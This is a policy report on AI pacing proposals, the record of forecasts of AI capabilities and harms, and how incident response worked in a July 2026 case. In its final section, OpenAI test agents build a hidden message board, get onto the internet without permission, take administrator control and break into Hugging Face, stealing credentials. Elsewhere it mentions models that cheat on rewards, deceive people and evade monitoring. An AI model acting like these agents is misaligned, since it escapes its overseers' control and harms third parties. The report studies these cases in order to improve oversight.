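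Anthropic slowed down in November anyway. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy had left room for such decisions, since Anthropic had written that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applied. The slowdown is evidence against the suspicion that the company loosened its promises only to keep racing. But outsiders could not have relied on Anthropic to slow down, and its managers may decide differently next time.

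### A threshold met by forecast

A company can cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold even if no single model replaces its staff. The threshold also applies if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. Automated research must plausibly be a major cause of the acceleration, and the acceleration must seem likely to increase.

Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency from better algorithms. The effective scale of training therefore grows by

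3 × 3 = 9 times

in a normal year, and by

9 × 9 = 81 times

in a year at double the rate.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the expected course of the company's research.

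Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, and Masrani's warning about trends applies to it, because no law guarantees that research will keep accelerating. There is still a good case for acting on the forecast. If the company waited to observe a full year of doubled progress, it would already have models that would have taken another year to build at the earlier pace, and the following year might bring an even larger jump. Declaring the threshold met too early leads to some extra scrutiny and perhaps some delay.

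The consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear. The requirement for outside review applies to reports on models that have crossed it, so a decision based on expected progress doesn't settle whether any current model triggers a review. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior, but the company says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

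### Pachocki's limit on general ability

Pachocki's proposal uses a measurement from pretraining, the stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results with the sign reversed:

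loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This number is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

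Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that learning to predict text produces most of the intelligence in modern AI, and that developers should therefore share how well their models predict text and use this measure to set safety standards. In a passage that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

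Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki expects surprises in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the limit.

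Such a limit would offer some protection against harms that nobody has listed. Developers could measure loss early, before training a model to write code or carry out tasks. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far below outside estimates.

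### What the loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as coding. That stage can add a lot of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which Faisal reports, show how much ability it can add. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures overall ability.

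| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fit this pattern: their scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss barely changed.

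A limit on pretraining loss could also push developers toward smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. Models trained with rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in how developers assign them. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese technology account 极客慢生活 (2026), cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit meant to give monitoring time to improve could therefore encourage a training method that makes monitoring harder.

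Developers could also find better ways to train models while waiting at the limit, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their models might then improve suddenly once the developers reached the milestone or abandoned the agreement. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, raises the same problem and argues that a pacing agreement should restrict AI research itself, for example by capping computing power.

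Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures:

- a score for overall capability after all training is complete;
- tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors;
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He would also place outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise recommends laws that provide for embedded evaluators and for speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In a related proposal, Amodei would have developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research.

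The capability score would fix the problem with o3, since it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's other two measures concern particular dangerous capabilities, so his alternative still relies on part of the threat list. Outsiders also can't verify the research measure without access to a company's internal data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organizations monitor such figures.

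### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Manheim points out that a common limit could treat companies unequally because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. Splitting the passage into 130 tokens gives the first model a loss of 0.92, while splitting it into 180 gives the second a loss of 0.67, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.70.

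Dividing the total by the number of words instead of tokens would remove this difference, and several OpenAI employees told Manheim that adjusting the measure would be easy. The companies would still need to test on the same text. Each currently uses its own data, so Kaplan warns that people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Stein-Perlman warns that if the test text were shared, a developer could make its model predict that text badly while hardly reducing the model's useful abilities. Manheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures. Auditors with access to the training process could probably catch the cruder attempts.

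### Forecasting an amount instead of a harm

Pachocki's limit avoids the kind of forecast that Popper thought impossible, because developers don't have to describe an unknown capability to stop before reaching it. But they still have to assume that danger rises as loss falls, and that it becomes unacceptable somewhere near the limit they choose.

That number has little support so far. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for following progress. A threat model includes an explanation of why a particular ability would be dangerous, which critics can challenge. Nobody has offered a comparable reason for stopping at 0.70 instead of 0.72, so the limit fails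 Deutsch's test that a good explanation should be hard to vary.

Forecasts of how much AI will progress can also be badly wrong. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reducing a model's loss from 0.80 to 0.70 would take a developer about four and a half years at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration came from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text. Either way, developers can't be sure how long they have to build better monitoring.

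Developers also need to decide when it is safe to go past the limit. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A new monitor might work well on every known kind of dangerous behavior and still miss one that appears only in stronger models. To judge whether the monitor is good enough, developers have to guess what those models might do and test whether the monitor would detect it, for instance by having a model secretly help an intruder reach a water plant's dosing controls. A general limit can give developers more time to develop such threat models, but they will still need the threat models before they continue.

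## How well forecasts of AI capabilities and harms have done

A developer that prepares for biological attacks relies on a different kind of forecast from one that would stop training at a fixed loss. Forecasts of quantities, such as test scores, have the best record. Specific capabilities have usually arrived earlier than forecasters expected. There is hardly any formal record for forecasts of which harms AI would cause, because few people published lists early and precise enough to score.

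### Trends in test scores and task length

The best-known trend in AI ability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent's chance of success on this curve is 50%. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, so it would succeed roughly half the time at tasks that take an expert that long.

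If the horizon doubles every d days, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the estimate with 228 tasks instead of 170. It found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, which is 588 days at the slowest of these rates and 267 at the fastest. Even if growth stays exponential, a forecast of when the horizon will reach 40 hours could be wrong by most of a year.

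In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the January forecast much too conservative.

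Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, although the horizon's doubling time did shorten from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135.

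AI models have since become too capable for METR's original tasks to measure the trend well. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. In response, METR used longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The trend is therefore probably a better guide to hacking, where an attacker either gets in or doesn't,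 than to harms that depend on judgment.

Statisticians and other critics have also questioned what the hours mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

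A more damaging criticism is that extrapolating METR's trend overstates how well AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A developer can use the trend to predict next year's test scores but needs other evidence to predict what people will accomplish with the model.

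### Who underestimated progress

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Most of the misses underestimated progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
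| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

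Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, also did well, as events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace.

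Todd attributed much of his error to hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He did better at forecasting the underlying causes. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of improvement would keep working through 2028, and so far they have: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

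Todd chose which forecasts to score, and forecasters look more accurate in other selections. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers only predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Of these tests, Cybench is the most relevant to developers' threat lists, because cyberattacks are among the most common threats on them.

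Trends are hardest to extrapolate when their causes change. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the finding suggests much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because most of the evidence METR found most informative is redacted.

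Masrani was therefore right to warn that no law keeps a trend going, though the trend broke upward. A developer that distrusts trend forecasts for this reason should plan for the possibility that it will have less time to prepare than they suggest, as well as the possibility that it will have more.

### Dates for named capabilities

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned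 to this outcome and to the scores that models achieved on three standard tests, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
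| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Giving a 2.3% chance to an event that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four unlikely outcomes together are stronger evidence of a mistake, although they are not independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The forecasters were evidently not pessimistic about technology in general, so a developer can't correct every forecast by moving the predicted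 date earlier.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions favored this rule because they concerned slow changes or rare events that did not occur. The tournament also did not show whose views on catastrophe to trust, because people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly.

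AI researchers made the largest error in forecasting a date. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

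Forecasts of specific events a year ahead have a more even record. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten checkable predictions and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The score depends partly on how bold the predictions were, and the publisher grades its own predictions but has left the failures in the record.

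### The virology test and the laboratory trial

The most direct check on forecasts about a threat that developers list concerns biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, before the study came out.

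The date mattered because the experts thought AI that could match the virologists would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate for the chance of one killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%, and 1.5% if such AI existed. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also made their models hard to trick and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

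These conditional estimates are the ones a safety policy most needs, but they are also the hardest to score. By far the most likely outcome is that 2028 passes with no such epidemic, whether the 1.5% figure is right or should have been 0.3%.

A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work, which is one step between a model's good test score and an epidemic. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers 77 forecasters who had predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

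| Group | Median forecast | Virologists' median | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, but it does make a jump to 27% or 40% look very unlikely for models of that generation. Superforecasters, who had done worst at predicting AI test scores, made the closest forecasts here, with a median of 16% for the group with language models. Among the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

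Forecasters therefore predicted too late a date for AI to pass the virology test and too early a date for it to help novices in the laboratory. A threshold based on the test alone would have taken effect before these models gave novices much practical help. A developer might accept that gap as a safety margin but should know its size, because stricter controls also block legitimate research.

### The early lists and the harms of 2025 and 2026

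To judge forecasts of content, one can compare early lists with later harms. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, tracked four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning content that leads people to change their beliefs or act on them;
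- model autonomy, which included copying itself out of the company, acquiring resources and automating AI research.

OpenAI described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". But it intended the categories as tripwires for any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision, so the list is a fair record of what they foresaw.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described five ways a machine might go wrong by accident. The machine might damage things its designers forgot to mention, exploit mistakes in its reward, behave badly when people can't check all its work, explore dangerously while learning, or fail in situations unlike its training. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner.

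The table compares both lists with some prominent harms of 2025 and 2026. The sorting is this report's own, and a reader could reasonably sort several rows differently.

| Harm | Closest early entry | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks | Cybersecurity (2023) | Named |
| Criminals use AI-generated content for scams and fraud | Persuasion, which mentions scams at its medium level (2023) | Named |
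| OpenAI's agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity and autonomy (2023), exploiting rewards (2016) | Partly named |
| An Anthropic model manipulates people during a cybersecurity test | Persuasion, which covers tests of social engineering (2023) | Partly named |
| ChatGPT allegedly encourages users' delusions | Persuasion, if read very broadly (2023) | Absent |
| People use AI to make sexual images of others without consent | None | Absent |

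Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI in cyberattacks, fraud and sexual imagery, but note that systematic data on such content is limited. The two incidents in the middle rows took place in July 2026. Both lists contained parts of what happened at Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that large groups of agents at OpenAI coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet, which neither list described.

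The allegation about delusions comes from lawsuits against OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, after Florida did in June. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

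OpenAI's persuasion category arguably covered delusions, since it included models able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. But OpenAI justified the category by citing elections, propaganda and control over governments, where somebody uses the model to influence other people. In the lawsuits, the alleged victims were ordinary users, and nobody had told the model to mislead them. A team working from the 2023 text would probably have tested political messages rather than long conversations with vulnerable people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework by the time the states sued.

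OpenAI wrote the list for catastrophic risks, and harm to individual users was outside its purpose. The omissions show that serious harms can develop outside such a list while a safety team works through it, but they do not show that the company overlooked a catastrophe.

The table lists no harm that matches OpenAI's second category. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There could have been no attacks because of those safeguards or, given the Active Site trial, because the models of the time helped so little.

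### Hindsight and broad categories

Anyone who sorts harms in this way already knows what happened, and broad categories make it easier to find a match. Almost any incident involving a computer fits under "cybersecurity", for example. A stricter test is whether someone who read the entry in 2023 would have prepared the right safeguard. The framework passes this test for criminal hacking because it described models that speed up attacks and the steps they might assist.

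The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear case. OpenAI's autonomy category included a model that could escape under the company's existing security, so anyone reading it had reason to test how well the company could confine its models. Outsiders also had evidence that models were capable of such an attack, and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry concludes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and test results had pointed to it. OpenAI had listed the danger but underestimated this particular model, and so failed to apply the list to it.

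Broad warnings are even easier to read as correct in hindsight. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their anniversary post recounts how AI agents escaped in 2026. Those events support their warning that AI systems may act against their developers' wishes. They are much weaker evidence for the prediction of extinction, because people who expect AI to cause serious but manageable accidents would also have expected something like them.

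### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

Experts disagreed about whether atomic energy was possible. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper the next day. By his own later account, he thought of a way to get power from atoms soon afterwards, while crossing a street.

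Rutherford had reasoned from experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms and got back less energy in total than they put in. Szilard imagined an element whose atoms release two neutrons when one neutron strikes them. Each of those neutrons could then strike another atom, so the number of reactions would double at every step:

1, 2, 4, 8, … , 2ⁿ

After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would be reacting at once, and an experimenter would have had to supply only the first neutron.

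Szilard foresaw the kind of danger and the outline of its mechanism, but not when it would arrive or which element could sustain a chain reaction. Some of his early candidates were wrong, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence that uranium atoms split until December 1938. Yet by 1934 Szilard understood enough to apply for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

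This gives some support to naming threats, since people began taking precautions against a partly specified danger more than a decade before the first atomic bomb. Rutherford's error is also a reason not to dismiss a threat just because the leading authority finds it implausible.

Critical rationalists can fairly reply that people pick out such successes afterwards. Historians remember Szilard because uranium turned out to have the property he needed. Other inventors and scientists have proposed mechanisms just as confidently and been wrong, and few people write about them. An official dividing a budget among all such warnings in 1933 could not easily have told that Szilard's would prove right. Szilard also wasn't prophesying in Deutsch's sense, because he had already made part of the discovery and was reasoning from an explanation.

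The reply is correct about single stories, but it doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. The organizers of the 2022 tournament and the team that surveyed the Active Site forecasters fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers, so failed forecasts stayed in the count. No comparable record exists for forecasts of content. Building one would mean collecting many early threat lists, including forgotten ones, and counting both the entries that came to nothing and the harms the lists missed. The table above counts only missed harms, for two lists that are well known partly because their authors became influential.

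In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

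The study shows that forecasting decades ahead isn't always hopeless. But its questions were deliberately chosen to cover matters that change slowly, and a country usually needs years of visible work to build a nuclear weapon. AI capabilities have doubled in months. Threat analysts may have the same advantage when an attack also needs slow, visible preparation, such as acquiring rare materials, but not when it needs only a better model.

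### What a policy needs from a forecast

An if-then commitment can still work when the forecast date is wrong, as happened with the virology test. The experts in the biorisk study were off by at least five years, but companies already testing for biological abilities could see in 2025 that their models had improved, and several added safeguards at release.

For safeguards with long lead times, a developer or government can calculate what a late date costs. Suppose that the attack on water plants requires a new system of manual controls, and that fitting it at every plant takes two years. If officials expect capable models in 2030, they start work in 2028. The period without protection is then

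gap = start date + building time − arrival date

If the models arrive in 2030, the gap is zero. If they arrive in 2027, the plants have no protection for three years, even if a test detects the capability on its first day. If they arrive in 2033, the plants will have paid for the controls three years early.

Recent forecasts that were wrong about AI capabilities mostly predicted them too late, so a developer has reason to plan from the early end of a forecast's range. In January, Cotra's central estimate was a horizon of 24 hours, but a safety team that wanted to be ready in four cases out of five would have prepared for models with a horizon of 40 hours. The laboratory trial is a reason not to plan every precaution from the early end. Designing a safeguard is fairly cheap, so a team can start when the early forecast suggests it, but wait for evidence from realistic trials before restricting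 what customers can do.

Better forecasts may soon cost much less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still need to find out how well AI forecasters do on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. A developer's main questions are conditional, such as how much restricting access would reduce the number of successful attacks.

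Predicting dates more accurately does not help with harms missing from the list. No forecast of test scores would have led OpenAI to prepare for the delusions alleged in the lawsuits, because none of its thresholds covered them. Protection against such a harm depends on how soon somebody notices it and what they can then do about it.

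## How well detection and response have done

Incident response has no equivalent of the forecasting tournaments, so its record consists mainly of individual cases. In the best documented case involving AI, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published timelines, so readers can calculate how long each part of the correction took.

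### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, traces the trouble to training runs in the spring. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal service to ask other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, until the service worked as a message board.

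Around May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. More than five weeks later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. While restoring it on July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and had a rebuilt service online early the next morning. Cybersecurity tests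 resumed on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon. Some began searching Hugging Face for help with their tasks. They first extracted internal data from its production systems on July 11, and over the next two days collected passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories.

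Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on the company's own systems, and on July 20 they connected it to the Hugging Face attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

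### Where the time went

The table assigns the main intervals to the parts of correction time. All times are in UTC, and some intervals overlap.

| Interval | Length | Part of correction time |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents (May 12) to a team noticing the board (about May 26) | 14 days | Onset to alert |
| Team noticing the board to OpenAI opening a security incident (July 5) | 40 days | Alert to recognition |
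| Alert about scanning (June 27) to the same security incident | 8 days | Recognition to decision |
| Security incident to rebuilt service (July 6) | 5 hours 26 minutes | Decision to containment, though the fix did not last |
| First data taken from Hugging Face (July 11, 4:38) to the agents' last action there (July 13, 14:14) | 2 days 10 hours | All four parts, at Hugging Face |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert (July 19, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours | Onset to alert, at OpenAI |
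| OpenAI's alert to staff starting to stop the tests (July 19, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes | Alert to decision |

The trouble lasted 68 days, from the first note to the afternoon when staff began stopping the tests. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed anything for the first 14 days, but for the other 54, somebody at the company had already seen a warning sign. Most of that time went to recognizing the problem and deciding what to do, while the rebuild on July 5 and 6 took less than six hours.

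The eight days after June 27 could count either as detection latency or as the result of a bad decision. The responders knew what the agents were doing, but they evidently did not see it as the start of something dangerous. A more sensitive alarm would not have shortened this period, because the alarm had already sounded and staff had investigated it.

If the incident is timed from the break-in, the longest delay was the wait for an alert. OpenAI didn't get one for more than eight days, and that alert concerned its own systems, which agents had attacked separately. Both measurements are useful for dividing a budget, because better escalation could have stopped the agents in May or June and better monitoring could have caught them in July.

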